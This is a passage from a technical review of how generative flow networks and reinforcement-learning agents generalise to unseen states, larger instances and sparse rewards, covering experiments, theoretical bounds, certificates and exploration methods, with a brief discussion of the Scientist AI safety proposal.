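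The task is also easier than it sounds with 75 per cent of the cells hidden. A cell away from the edge has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and the chance that all eight are hidden is $0.75^8$, or about 10 per cent. Most hidden cells therefore have at least one visible neighbour, which often has the same reward because the rewards come in blocks. Filling in such cells is closer to interpolation than to making predictions about a molecule with an unfamiliar fragment.

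The advantage of detailed balance is unexpected because it resembles TD learning, which generalised far less than learning from fixed targets in the Atari experiments. Krichel and colleagues suggest that learning a flow for every state helps detailed balance to generalise. The grid may also avoid the usual problems with bootstrapping, because every visible cell is a possible endpoint and actual rewards therefore enter the loss all along a path, whereas an Atari agent may wait hundreds of steps for a reward. The difference between the losses was small and was measured in a single toy environment, and Krichel and colleagues call for tests in harder ones.

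A third method, a version of detailed balance that builds the reward at each intermediate state into that state's flow, did best. On this grid, however, those rewards are what the experiment hides. Unless the experiment also withheld the hidden cells' rewards from this method, its success isn't evidence of generalisation.

### Longer paths than in training

Krichel and colleagues also hid cells by distance, which tests generalisation to larger instances rather than to scattered new states. When training allowed no path longer than seven moves, a model trained with detailed balance put the unseen high-reward regions in exactly the right places. When training allowed up to 12 moves on a larger grid, the model did worse on distant cells with a coordinate of 14 or 15.

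The grid sizes are a likely explanation. Seven moves in one direction reach the far edge of an 8 by 8 grid. If the first test used that size, every coordinate value had occurred in training, and the hidden cells were only new combinations of familiar values. No path of 12 moves can reach a coordinate of 14. If each coordinate value has its own input to the network, as in Atanackovic and Bengio's grid, the input for 14 is never active during training, and its weights keep their arbitrary starting values.

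This matches the gap between interpolation and extrapolation in Packer and colleagues' control tasks. The grid results also show that success can depend on how the designer encodes the input. A network that receives the coordinate as a single number could at least extend a trend to 14, although the trend might be wrong.

### Molecules, where almost everything is hidden

In the standard molecule task, the model attaches building blocks to one another, choosing from 100 to 2,000 possible actions at each step, according to *Generative Augmented Flow Networks* (2022). Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues trained on up to a million samples, at most one in $10^{10}$ of the possible states. After 100,000 samples, the 1,000 best molecules from their GFlowNet had an average reward of 7.98, against 7.52 for proximal policy optimisation. After a million samples, the averages were 8.17 and 7.82. The model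 would be very unlikely to find such molecules in so large a space if it had learned nothing that applied to new ones. But a model could achieve the same rewards while giving one family of good molecules a thousand times the right probability and missing another.

Without the true distribution, researchers need a substitute that they can measure on a limited set of molecules. Nica and colleagues tried several ways to score molecule-building GFlowNets on a test set, across several drug-design tasks and training methods. One score correlated strongly with how well a model generated varied batches of high-scoring molecules, and they recommend using it to choose which model should propose molecules for the laboratory. The correlation doesn't establish that the chosen model's probabilities are right, because putting extra probability on good candidates improves search performance.

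Offline training leaves an even larger share of objects unseen. In the molecule experiment of *Beyond the Proxy*, the dataset contains 1,500 construction sequences from a moderately trained GFlowNet, which cover at most about $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ of the space. The usual approach fits a reward predictor to these molecules and trains a GFlowNet on its predictions, which adds the predictor's errors to the GFlowNet's own. *Beyond the Proxy* proposes a method without such a predictor. It evaluates models by the number of distinct kinds of molecule they find with rewards above 7 and above 7.5, so this experiment too measures search and not the accuracy of the distribution. In the graph experiments, offline models ranked unseen objects well but gave them the wrong total probability, which suggests that search performance and distributional accuracy can differ most in offline training.

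Language models can also learn with GFlowNet losses, which should encourage varied solutions to a problem. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used these losses to train small and medium-sized language models on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. They then tested the models, without further training, on puzzles with a target of 42. The models struggled to keep their solutions both accurate and varied. Changing the target changes which solutions earn a reward, so this test involves a distribution shift and is harder than generating new objects under a familiar reward. A model can do well at 24 by learning which products and sums tend to lead there, but this is little help in reaching 42.

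## When do these models fail after seeing most of the space, and what can be guaranteed?

The coloured-graph experiments hid a tenth of the objects, and the grid experiments hid about three quarters. These percentages can be misleading, because a GFlowNet may have access to more than nine tenths of a space and still have no information about the part that matters.

### One missing item

In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) construct such a case with a model that builds sets. It starts with an empty set and adds items from a collection of $W$ until the set has $T$ of them. Each item $i$ has a fixed log-utility $u_i$, and the reward of a finished set $S$ is $\exp(\sum_{i \in S} u_i)$. During training, the model never adds item 1. The share of all sets that it can still build is

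$$\binom{W-1}{T}\Big/\binom{W}{T} = 1 - \frac{T}{W}.$$

A collection of 32 items has 4,960 sets of 3 items, and 4,495 of them (90.6 per cent) lack item 1. This share approaches 100 per cent as the collection grows.

Suppose item 1 has a log-utility of 1 and every other item has 0. The 465 sets with item 1 then have a reward of $e \approx 2.72$ each, and the others have a reward of 1. The unseen 9.4 per cent of the sets should therefore receive

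$$\frac{465\,e}{465\,e + 4495} \approx 22\%$$

of the probability. If item 1 had a log-utility of −1 instead, they should receive 3.7 per cent. The training data are identical in the two cases, so no learning method can tell them apart. When the log-utility is 1, a model that never adds item 1 puts 22 per cent of its probability in the wrong place. A network that assumes item 1 is like the others misplaces about 13 per cent. The technical name for this misplaced share is the total variation distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

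The reward has a very simple structure, and a network could learn the other 31 utilities perfectly. In principle, one training set containing item 1 would then be enough to work out the missing utility. The hidden graphs in the previous section were easier in this respect because they used the same colours and links as the visible ones. The missing item is more like the grid coordinate of 14 that no training path could reach.

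Da Silva and colleagues ran the experiment with random log-utilities and sets of 6 items, chosen from 32 in one version and 64 in the other. Excluding item 1 left 81.25 per cent of the possible sets in the first version and 90.62 per cent in the second. The model failed to learn the right distribution in either version. The same network succeeded when it trained on its own samples with some random actions mixed in.

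The two percentages are based on the sets that training could have produced. In 1,500 rounds of 128 sets, it produced at most 192,000, out of about 906,000 in the first version and 75 million in the second. The successful model in the second version therefore learned the distribution after building at most 0.26 per cent of the sets. Training on a tiny sample that could include any item worked better than training with access to nine tenths of the space but never to item 1. This is good evidence for the generalisation hypothesis, at least for rewards in which each item contributes independently.

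### What a small loss guarantees

The failed models had a low loss on their training samples. Da Silva and colleagues prove a bound that explains how this can happen. Let $p$ be the learned distribution, $\pi$ the target, $q$ the uniform distribution and $p_E$ the distribution of finished objects in training. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, \pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\Big(\sum_x \frac{q(x)^2}{p_E(x)}\Big)\, L},$$

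where $L$ is the average trajectory-balance loss on the training samples, calculated with the correct total reward $Z$. The sum measures the mismatch between training and uniform sampling. It equals 1 when training samples every object equally often, and it grows as some objects become rare.

In the example with 3 items from 32, suppose item 1 appears in one training set per 100,000. The sum is then about 880, so the same loss allows an error about 30 times as large as under uniform sampling. If item 1 never appears, the sum is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. For samplers that add item 1 very rarely, da Silva and colleagues calculated sums of about 1,200 with 32 items and 457 with 64. Ordinary sampling with some random actions gave sums of 2.3 and 2.2.

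The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a numerical limit. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant that, in the proof, equals half the number of objects. For 4,960 sets, the constant is 2,480, so even under uniform sampling the bound on the error falls below 1 only when the loss is below about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The bound also does not show that uniform sampling is best, because it does not address how hard the loss is to minimise. In the coloured-graph experiments, offline training on uniformly chosen graphs often gave poor distributions.

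Krichel and colleagues, whose grid experiments appear in the previous section, prove two earlier bounds. The first is a classical supervised-learning bound based on the Rademacher complexity defined earlier. It assumes that the training sequences are independent samples from a fixed distribution, which Krichel and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Their second bound drops this assumption. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and $Z$ is known, then

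$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\mathcal{L}_{TB}] \;\le\; \frac{M}{\sqrt2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\mathcal{L}_{TB}]^{1/4} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\mathcal{L}_{TB}].$$

The left side is the average loss on sequences from the correct distribution, and the right side uses only the model's own samples. The fourth root makes the guarantee weak. With $M = 10$, an average loss of 0.0001 on the model's samples guarantees only that the average loss on sequences from the correct distribution is below about 0.71.

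Knowing $Z$ is a strong assumption, because it reveals how much reward is missing. In the example with 3 items from 32, the total reward is about 5,759. A model that never adds item 1 gives each set without item 1 a probability of 1/4,495 instead of 1/5,759. With the correct $Z$, its loss on each of these sets is $(\ln \frac{5759}{4495})^2 \approx 0.06$, so the error is detectable. In practice the model has to estimate $Z$, and its estimate can converge to 4,495, which makes the loss on these sets zero.

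The theory of GFlowNet training that Hu and colleagues published in October 2026 does not need to know $Z$, but it depends on coverage. It measures error by adding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences in both directions, a quantity that is zero only for identical distributions. For trajectory balance, the result implies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2\,C L'},$$

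where $L'$ is half the average squared logarithm in the loss. To find $C$, one takes the difference between the model's probability and the correct probability for each construction sequence, rescales these differences to sum to 1, and divides each by how often training samples that sequence. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. With $L' = 0.0001$, the limit is about 0.09 if $C = 10$ and 0.9 if $C = 1{,}000$.

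On-policy training doesn't guarantee a small $C$. If a model gives some sequence a billionth of its correct probability and trains only on its own samples, $C$ is at least about half a billion. This is the peptide case from the first section.

Hu and colleagues also prove that training converges. After $N$ steps, the expected error is at most of order $\epsilon + 1/\sqrt{N}$, where $\epsilon$ reflects imbalances that small changes to the parameters cannot correct. For a lookup table, which cannot generalise, $\epsilon$ is zero. A table can be the ideal case because the theory assumes adequate coverage, so the guarantee covers optimisation but not generalisation to unvisited regions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage and their other conditions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

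### Certificates for new samples

The bounds above contain quantities that nobody can calculate for a large space. Researchers can, however, use samples to compute a certificate, which is an upper limit on the error that holds with high probability. Da Silva and colleagues used PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to obtain the first informative certificates for GFlowNets.

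PAC-Bayes applies to a random choice of network. Instead of one setting of the parameters, training produces a distribution $P$ over settings, usually a small cloud around a central one. The researchers must also choose a reference distribution $Q$ without using the $m$ samples reserved for the certificate. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{true error}(P) \;\le\; \text{measured error}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

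The KL term penalises fitting the reserved samples. If $P$ stays close to $Q$, it cannot have memorised much about them. With $m = 12{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a divergence of 100 adds 0.07 to the measured error, while a divergence of 24,000 adds 1, which makes the guarantee worthless because the error can never exceed 1.

Da Silva and colleagues kept the divergence small by learning $Q$ from data. They drew 30,000 construction sequences, trained $Q$ on 18,000 of them, adjusted $P$ on all 30,000, and computed the certificate on the 12,000 that were not used to train $Q$. They did this for four tasks: sets, bags (sets in which items can repeat), sequences with additive rewards, and eight-letter DNA strings that bind to a human protein. Da Silva and colleagues call the resulting limits, which were below 1 on all four tasks, remarkably tight.

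Their error measure comes from *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025). The measure compares the model's probabilities with the rewards on a small batch of finished objects. If two objects have rewards of 1 and 3, their correct shares within the batch are 25 and 75 per cent. If the model gives both the same probability, its shares are 50 and 50 per cent, and the error is 0.25. Averaged over many batches, this error had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the total variation distance on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute.

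More popular measures were less reliable. One divides the average reward of the model's samples by the average reward under the correct distribution and caps the result at 100 per cent. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues tested it on two GFlowNet variants that provably sample from the wrong distribution, because they lack a constraint on the flows into finished objects. Both scored 100 per cent on every task they were tested on. A standard GFlowNet scored between 81 and 97 per cent, although it learned the correct distribution much better. The faulty variants also found more high-reward objects, so they would have looked better in a typical search experiment.

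The certificates can also miss errors, because their batches come from the same sampler as the training data. In the missing-item example, a model that never adds item 1 divides its probability correctly among all the other sets. Every batch from the training sampler would give an error of zero, even though 22 per cent of the probability was in the wrong place. A certificate therefore covers generalisation to new states from the same sampler, but not to a shifted distribution.

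The calculation also requires independent sequences from a fixed distribution. A GFlowNet that trains on its own samples does not meet this requirement, because each update changes the distribution it samples from. The DNA task is a lenient test, because 30,000 samples could include up to 46 per cent of the possible strings.

Da Silva and colleagues use a second kind of bound to explain which tasks are hard to certify. It multiplies a penalty similar to the square root above by

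$$\max_\tau\, |\tau| \ln\frac{b}{\alpha} \;-\; H,$$

where $|\tau|$ is the length of a construction sequence, $b$ is the largest number of choices at any step along it, and $\alpha$ is a small share of random actions that keeps every probability above zero. $H$ is the entropy of the target, which is large when the probability is spread over many sequences and near zero when it is concentrated on a few.

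With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a target that gives all full-length strings equal probability, the multiplier is $8 \ln 100 \approx 37$ for the DNA strings and $50 \ln 100 \approx 230$ for peptides of 50 amino acids. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so the peptides need about 39 times as many samples for the same guarantee, other things being equal. If almost all the reward belongs to a single string, $H$ falls to about zero and the multipliers rise to 48 and 380. Long sequences and sharply peaked rewards therefore weaken the guarantee. The model may still be good, but its error could be larger without violating the guarantee.

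One response is to divide the space among several models. Da Silva and colleagues trained separate GFlowNets on different parts of the construction graph, and another to distribute the flow among them. Each model has shorter sequences to learn, and exploring every part no longer depends on a single model. This approach found high-reward objects faster than a single GFlowNet and produced more accurate distributions.

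### A safety proposal that depends on the approximation

Errors in unsampled regions matter most when people rely on a network's probabilities for safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. To answer a question, it would average the predictions of all possible theories, weighted by how probable the data make each one. Computing this average exactly is impractical, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. The aim is to avoid settling on one explanation when many fit, which was the hidden-uncertainty problem in the guessing game with clothes. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* points out that several causal models can remain compatible even with infinite observational data. With suitable prior assumptions,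 an exact average would show that the value of item 1 in the game is unknown. The proposal makes the network's reliability, however, conditional on good training "on the relevant domains and theories". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the safety of neural networks is hard to prove mathematically and that Scientist AI still uses them. A more sceptical essay, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, predicts that the method will fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on a related bound on harm, raises the question of whether anyone can enforce the bound's conditions without assuming its conclusion. Even the exact average could be confidently wrong if the prior favoured theories that share a mistake. The GFlowNet bounds offer little reassurance about the network's approximation, since they all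 become uninformative in regions that training never samples.

### Actions that a network cannot tell apart

More data would have solved the missing-item problem, but a network can fail even after seeing every object if its architecture represents two different actions identically.

Many GFlowNets that build graphs use graph neural networks, which compute a list of numbers for each node. Each layer updates a node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. Two nodes whose surroundings look alike at every distance end up with the same numbers, even if they occupy different positions in the graph.

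Da Silva, Alves and colleagues tested the consequences on graphs of eight unlabelled nodes, each with exactly three neighbours. The model had to choose between adding two links that lead to different graphs, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. All the nodes and all the possible links look alike to an ordinary graph network, so it has to give both links the same probability, and it built each graph half the time. In all four examples, its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training.

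The remedy was to let the policy look one step ahead by also computing a description of the graph that each link would produce. The network can distinguish the two resulting graphs, and the look-ahead version learned the right probabilities. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues prove that this version can represent everything the ordinary one can and more, though it has to process every possible next graph. They also prove that ordinary graph networks can represent any distribution over trees, provided each step adds one link to a single growing tree. Labels such as atom types also help, because they make exact symmetry less common.

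### Planning problems with more objects

Expressiveness also affects generalisation to larger instances. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025; experiments first published in 2023) trained graph networks on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. A problem consists of objects, a list of facts about them and a goal, such as a particular tower of blocks. The names and number of actions change with the objects, so the policy assigns a probability to each possible next state rather than to each action.

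The networks were trained with an actor-critic method. In the results below, the policy always moved to the most probable next state it had not yet visited.

| Problem | Training instances | Test instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Carry balls to another room | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
| Operate a lift | Up to 8 floors, 5 passengers | Up to 59 floors, 29 passengers | 30 of 30 |
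| Visit the cells of a grid | Up to 9 cells | 16–100 cells | 24 of 24 |
| Collect rewards among obstacles | Grids up to 10 wide | Grids 15–25 wide | 12 of 15 |
| Find keys and open doors | Smaller | Larger | 11 of 14 |
| Collect spanners and tighten nuts | Up to 4 nuts | Up to 12 nuts | 15 of 22 |
| Deliver packages by truck and plane (Logistics) | Smaller | Larger | 8 of 22 |

Performance on the first four problems is much better than extrapolation on the control tasks earlier in this report. The symbolic descriptions probably help, because a fact such as "block A is on block B" means the same thing however many blocks there are. A pixel image or a separate input for each coordinate does not have this property.

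The failures had several causes. In Logistics, the network cannot determine whether the vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city, because doing so involves relating more objects than its message passing can handle together. Even its eight successful plans had a combined length 64 times that of the shortest possible plans. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added a fact stating whether each package was in its destination city, the success rate rose from 36 to 91 per cent.

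The remaining errors came from the training objective. Finding the shortest plan in Logistics is intractable in general, so no compact policy can do it for every instance, although simple policies can always reach the goal. Training for the shortest plan therefore pushes the network towards a policy that cannot generalise. After Ståhlberg and colleagues changed the objective to reaching the goal without looping, the policy solved every test instance, with plans only 11 per cent longer than the shortest known ones. They expected the same two changes to work for the keys and doors but had not yet shown it.

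The network's depth also limits reward collection. Information travels one link per layer, so the 30-layer network cannot measure distances longer than 30 links. If the nearest reward is farther away than that, an agent may fail to move towards it.

The spanner problem is different, because the network is expressive enough to solve it. An agent that reaches the nuts with too few spanners can no longer succeed, and training apparently sampled too few of these dead ends. When Ståhlberg and colleagues calculated the values of the training states exactly instead of estimating them from samples, the policy solved all 22 test instances. This failure is closer to the missing item, since the network lacked the samples to learn the answer.

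The choice of training states also mattered in other problems. Training on single steps from randomly chosen states worked better than training on longer paths that followed the agent and covered the space less evenly. A perfect test score still doesn't prove that a policy solves every instance. Older logical methods can provide such proofs, but they become impractical as the training problems grow.

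### Longer tours

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are about $5 \times 10^{155}$ possible round trips through 100 cities and about $2 \times 10^{2564}$ through 1,000. Researchers often train a network on the smaller size and hope it also works on the larger one.

In *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026), a model trained on 100 cities remained competitive on 500 and 1,000, with tours only slightly longer than those of models trained at the larger sizes. Transfer from large maps to small ones also worked well. The network scores possible connections, while a conventional optimisation step excludes solutions that break into separate loops. Because that step applies to any number of cities, only the network's scoring has to generalise.

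The number of training maps also matters. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares the same network trained on 1 million and on 10 million random maps of 100 cities. The larger set improved the tours at that size and significantly improved transfer to maps of 200, 500 and 1,000 cities. The added variety helped much as extra levels did in CoinRun. The final models trained on 60 million maps, each used once.

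One source of difficulty is that these maps have cities at random points in a square with sides of length 1, so the cities get closer together as their number grows. The average distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.05 for 100 cities and 0.016 for 1,000. On a large map, a network that receives raw distances must therefore handle much shorter ones than it usually saw in training. If the designer rescales the distances around each city to a standard size, the local patterns on a large map look much like those on a small one, which turns part of the extrapolation into interpolation.

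## What does sparse reward change?

A model trained on a sparse reward may never find a rewarded object, which is a failure of exploration. It may also find a few and then predict wrongly which other objects earn a reward, which is a failure of generalisation. These are easy to confuse because either one leaves a model that rarely produces good objects, but they need different fixes. A better network does not help if no sample earned a reward, and more searching does not correct a network that generalises wrongly from the rewarded objects it has found.

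Suppose that one object in a million earns a reward. The chance that 100,000 uniform samples contain at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes about 3 million samples, and a hundred rewarded examples take about 100 million. (Pretraining can make early successes far more likely for language models, which the next section covers.)

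Even these figures can be optimistic, because a model that chooses its construction steps at random does not sample objects uniformly. *Generative Augmented Flow Networks* uses a 64-by-64 grid with a reward of 1 at three goals near the corners and zero elsewhere. Uniform sampling would hit a goal about once in 1,400 attempts, but a model that picks every step at random may almost never reach a goal at the far end of an edge, as in the 100-state chain described earlier. To address this, the paper adds an exploration bonus at every step.

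### What a single find reveals

Rewarded examples are also far more informative than failures. Suppose that a DNA string of 20 letters earns a reward only if ten of its positions hold particular letters, which is true of one string in $4^{10}$, or about a million. A learner that knows ten positions matter and has found one rewarded string must still work out which ten, and there are 184,756 possibilities. A failed string rules out a set of ten positions only if it matches the rewarded string at all ten, so 100,000 random failures eliminate only about a tenth of the possibilities. A second rewarded string must match the first at the ten positions that matter. If it also matches at two others by chance, only 66 possibilities remain.

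The learner can use fewer tests by changing the first string one letter at a time, which identifies all ten positions in 20 tests. Under a sparse reward, a generator can learn more from such variants than from unrelated strings, because almost all unrelated strings score zero. This is an exception to the suggestion in an earlier section that a generator learns less from variants of one peptide than from unrelated peptides. However, testing variants does not help the learner find a second, unrelated way to earn the reward.

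A model that trains on its own samples makes this choice implicitly. Suppose a second family of rewarded strings also makes up one in a million strings, and that after its first find the model spends 99 per cent of its samples nearby. If it spreads the rest as before, its chance of hitting the second family falls to one in 100 million per sample. If it instead learns a feature shared by both families, the chance rises. Early finds therefore affect where the model samples, which limits what it can infer next. *DGFN* (2023) draws training samples from a second, slower-changing copy of the network to try to keep the model from settling on its early finds.

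### A perfect fit to worthless objects

GFlowNet losses use the logarithm of the reward, so designers replace a reward of zero with a small number $\epsilon$. If every object in a batch has reward $\epsilon$, a model can bring its trajectory-balance loss to zero by always building the same zero-reward object and estimating $Z$ as $\epsilon$. Training on its own samples will then never correct the model, because every sample is that same object and gives zero loss.

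Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, studied this problem on all 65,536 strings of eight letters from an alphabet of four, with artificial scores. In one setting, 92 per cent of the strings had a reward of only 0.0001. Each model took half of every batch from another source, except for a baseline trained only on its own samples. The table gives the average share of high-reward regions the models found.

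| Source of the other half | No strings excluded | 92% of strings excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random strings | 100% | 99.8% |
| A second network that proposes strings | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Replay of earlier finds, favouring high rewards | 75.7% | 38.5% |
| Replay from two separate stores | 72.3% | 35.2% |
| None (own samples only) | 81.0% | 17.4% |

Replay can only repeat what the model has already visited. The version with two stores spent up to 93 per cent of its samples on strings one letter away from an excluded string, without reaching the good regions.

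When 92 per cent of strings were excluded, ordinary replay still had the smallest average distribution error, 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.51 with random strings. A model can therefore fit most of the probability well and still miss most of the separate regions that contain good objects.

Random strings succeed here because the space is small. Even 32 random strings per step would add up to 128,000 over 4,000 steps, about twice as many strings as exist. The same method would be hopeless for peptides, where the space is far larger. In such a small space, the best models could also have seen most of the strings, so the experiment measures discovery and fit but not generalisation to unseen strings.

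### Too many poor objects

Even after a model has found good objects, it can keep producing too many poor ones. Shen and colleagues studied this problem by comparing the average reward of a model's samples with the average under the correct distribution, $\sum_x R(x)^2/Z$. For the four strings in the first section, with rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the correct average is $22/8 = 2.75$. A model that picks letters at random averages 2.

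An untrained network chooses its steps almost at random, so it usually starts below the target. The common practice of raising rewards to a power between 3 and 10 widens the gap, but it gives rare, high-reward molecules a larger share of the probability. If molecules that bind ten times as strongly are a thousand times rarer, together they should receive only a hundredth as much probability as the weaker ones without the exponent. Cubing the reward makes the two shares equal.

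Training closes this gap slowly and sometimes incompletely. After training on Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues' molecule task, a molecule's log-probability increased by only 0.58 for each unit increase in its log-reward. At that rate, a molecule with 1,000 times the reward of another is only about 55 times as probable. Rank correlation, a common test on held-out molecules, cannot detect this error because the molecules are still in the correct order.

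Shen and colleagues also examined where the flow goes when an object has many construction orders. Suppose that a model builds strings by adding letters at either end, and that high rewards come from a shared motif of $k$ letters. A string of $n$ letters has $2^{n-1}$ construction orders. If the backward policy is even, the share of the string's flow that passes through the bare motif, averaged over the motif's possible positions, is

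$$\frac{1}{n-k+1}.$$

For a motif of 6 letters in a string of 50, this is about 2 per cent. So the model rarely builds the rewarded part first, even though doing so would lead it to new strings that contain that part. A learned backward policy does not reliably help, because trajectory balance tends to reinforce whichever construction orders the model sampled early.

They proposed three changes to training. The first, prioritised replay, trains the model on a second batch after each batch of new objects, with half of the second batch drawn from the top 10 per cent of everything found so far. The second gives the network the state that each action leads to, much like the look-ahead policy in the previous section. The third trains the backward policy to favour partial objects that also occur in other high-reward finds, scoring each partial object by the average reward of the other finds that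 contain it.

The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time. It gives the number of training rounds until the average reward reached the target or, if it never did, the final average as a percentage of the target.

| Task | Number of objects | Trajectory balance | With replay | With look-ahead too | With substructure credit too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags of 13 letters | 27,132 | 13,820 | 20,575 | 8,880 | 7,440 |
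| DNA that binds the protein SIX6 | 65,536 | 98.0% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 4,560 |
| DNA that binds the protein PHO4 | 1,048,576 | 78.3% | 80.2% | 79.6% | 73% |
| Small molecules (QM9) | 58,765 | 8,405 | 4,735 | 5,630 | 98.5% |
| Molecules that bind the enzyme sEH | 34,012,224 | 45,840 | 19,390 | 9,920 | 5,570 |

(Shen and colleagues give the number of bags as about 100 billion, which counts every order of the letters separately.)

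All three changes together worked best on three tasks, and on the sEH molecules they reached the target eight times as fast as plain trajectory balance. On PHO4 and QM9 they did worse than plain trajectory balance. Shen and colleagues suggest that substructure credit may overfit, and that it depends on how much of the reward comes from an object's parts.

Replay alone did not help the model reach the target sooner on the bags, where the reward is sparse. A bag earns 10 or 30 if it contains at least seven copies of one letter, and 0.01 otherwise. Only about one in 150 random constructions does. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) warns that replay weighted by reward can increasingly favour high-reward samples found early and reduce coverage. This fits the results of Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner.

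The SIX6 result shows that exploration is not the only obstacle. Plain trajectory balance sampled 800,000 strings, 12 times as many as exist, and still fell short of the target. On sEH, by contrast, the full combination reached the target after sampling at most 89,120 molecules, or 0.26 per cent of the space. To do so, it almost certainly had to generalise to molecules it had not built. By round 10,000 it had also found 867 distinct good molecules, compared with 140 for the plain method.

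Neither result shows that the probabilities were right. For the four strings, a model that produces BB 58 per cent of the time and AA the rest of the time has the correct average reward but never produces AB or BA. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of their measure. They also did not test the models on held-out objects.

### Exploring beyond the best route

In RL, exploration can improve performance on new levels even when the agent easily finds the reward in training. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) showed this on a 5-by-5 grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent was trained to reach an adjacent corner, always starting from the same corner, and was then tested from a different one.

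Both of their agents stored values in a table, so neither could generalise from one cell to another. One explored by occasionally acting at random. The other added a bonus to each action's value,

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Both soon acted perfectly in training. From the new start, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the other did much worse and varied widely between runs. The bonus had led the first agent through cells that the best training route never visits.

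For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, which trains several value estimates and explores where they disagree. It is designed to ignore uncertainty that comes only from not knowing which level the agent is in, since more data would not remove it. On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it extends, and its mean was close to that of IDAAC. These scores do not show how much of the gain came from wider coverage and how much from learning the training levels better. EDE also scored 11.7 per cent on Crafter, a survival game, against 4.3 per cent for a similar agent with ordinary exploration. But Crafter generates a new level for every episode, so it has no separate set of test levels.

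The grid test was easy in that the agent could have reached every test state during training. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) asked whether exploration also helps with states the agent cannot reach during training. In their example, an agent must move to the centre of a cross from one of its four ends. Each of four training levels has its own background colour and starting end, so colour perfectly predicts the right action along the best routes. An agent trained only on those routes fails when the background has a new colour. If it also visits the other ends in each level, it sees every colour with every action, and colour no longer predicts the right action.

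But exploration can also produce bad training targets. When a value-based agent tries an unusual action, it has to estimate the value of the next state, which it may rarely have trained on. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, with 200 training levels and 200 unreachable test levels. Adding random moves to a DQN agent's data slightly improved its test performance but made its value estimates less accurate.

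Their method, Explore-Go, starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps and discards the data from them. The agent then tries to solve the level from wherever it ended up, which gives it varied starting points and more accurate targets. In the four rooms, Explore-Go generalised better than the part of EDE that keeps agents exploring throughout training, although the EDE version visited more states and actions. Explore-Go also improved PPO's performance on new levels, even though PPO's training performance got worse.

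Wider coverage is thus most useful when the test states are reachable in training, or when the extra states contradict a misleading pattern and have accurate targets. It cannot help if the misleading pattern holds in every reachable state. For example, an agent that explored all 100,000 of Langosco and colleagues' original CoinRun levels would find the coin only at the right-hand end. Most of the evidence for Explore-Go also comes from tasks in which the agent must reach a particular place.

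### Searching very large spaces

Several recent methods make rewarded objects easier to find by restricting the search. In *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model builds molecules from up to eight blocks, chosen from 105 types. In each training round, the model can use only some of these types. The method favours types that have occurred in high-reward molecules and gives a bonus to those it has tried less often. Allowing 50 types leaves about 0.26 per cent of the eight-block combinations. The selection changes between rounds, so no type has to stay excluded, unlike item 1 in the previous section.

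The method found 14,913 distinct molecules with rewards above 7.5, compared with 2,507 for ordinary trajectory balance. Restricting the types at random gave 2,188, so the gain came from choosing good blocks, not from the smaller space. The method used about 100 extra reward evaluations per round to choose the blocks, in addition to the 400 training samples that every method received.

*Partial GFlowNet* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds molecules from up to 12 blocks, which gives more than $10^{24}$ possible molecules. It restricts the available blocks, and moves to another region when the model stops finding good molecules quickly enough. Combined with a local search around earlier finds, the restriction raised the number of distinct high-reward molecules from 8 to 2,626 with trajectory balance, and from 17,898 to 141,115 with flow matching. Switching the loss from trajectory balance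 to flow matching increased the number even more than the restriction did.

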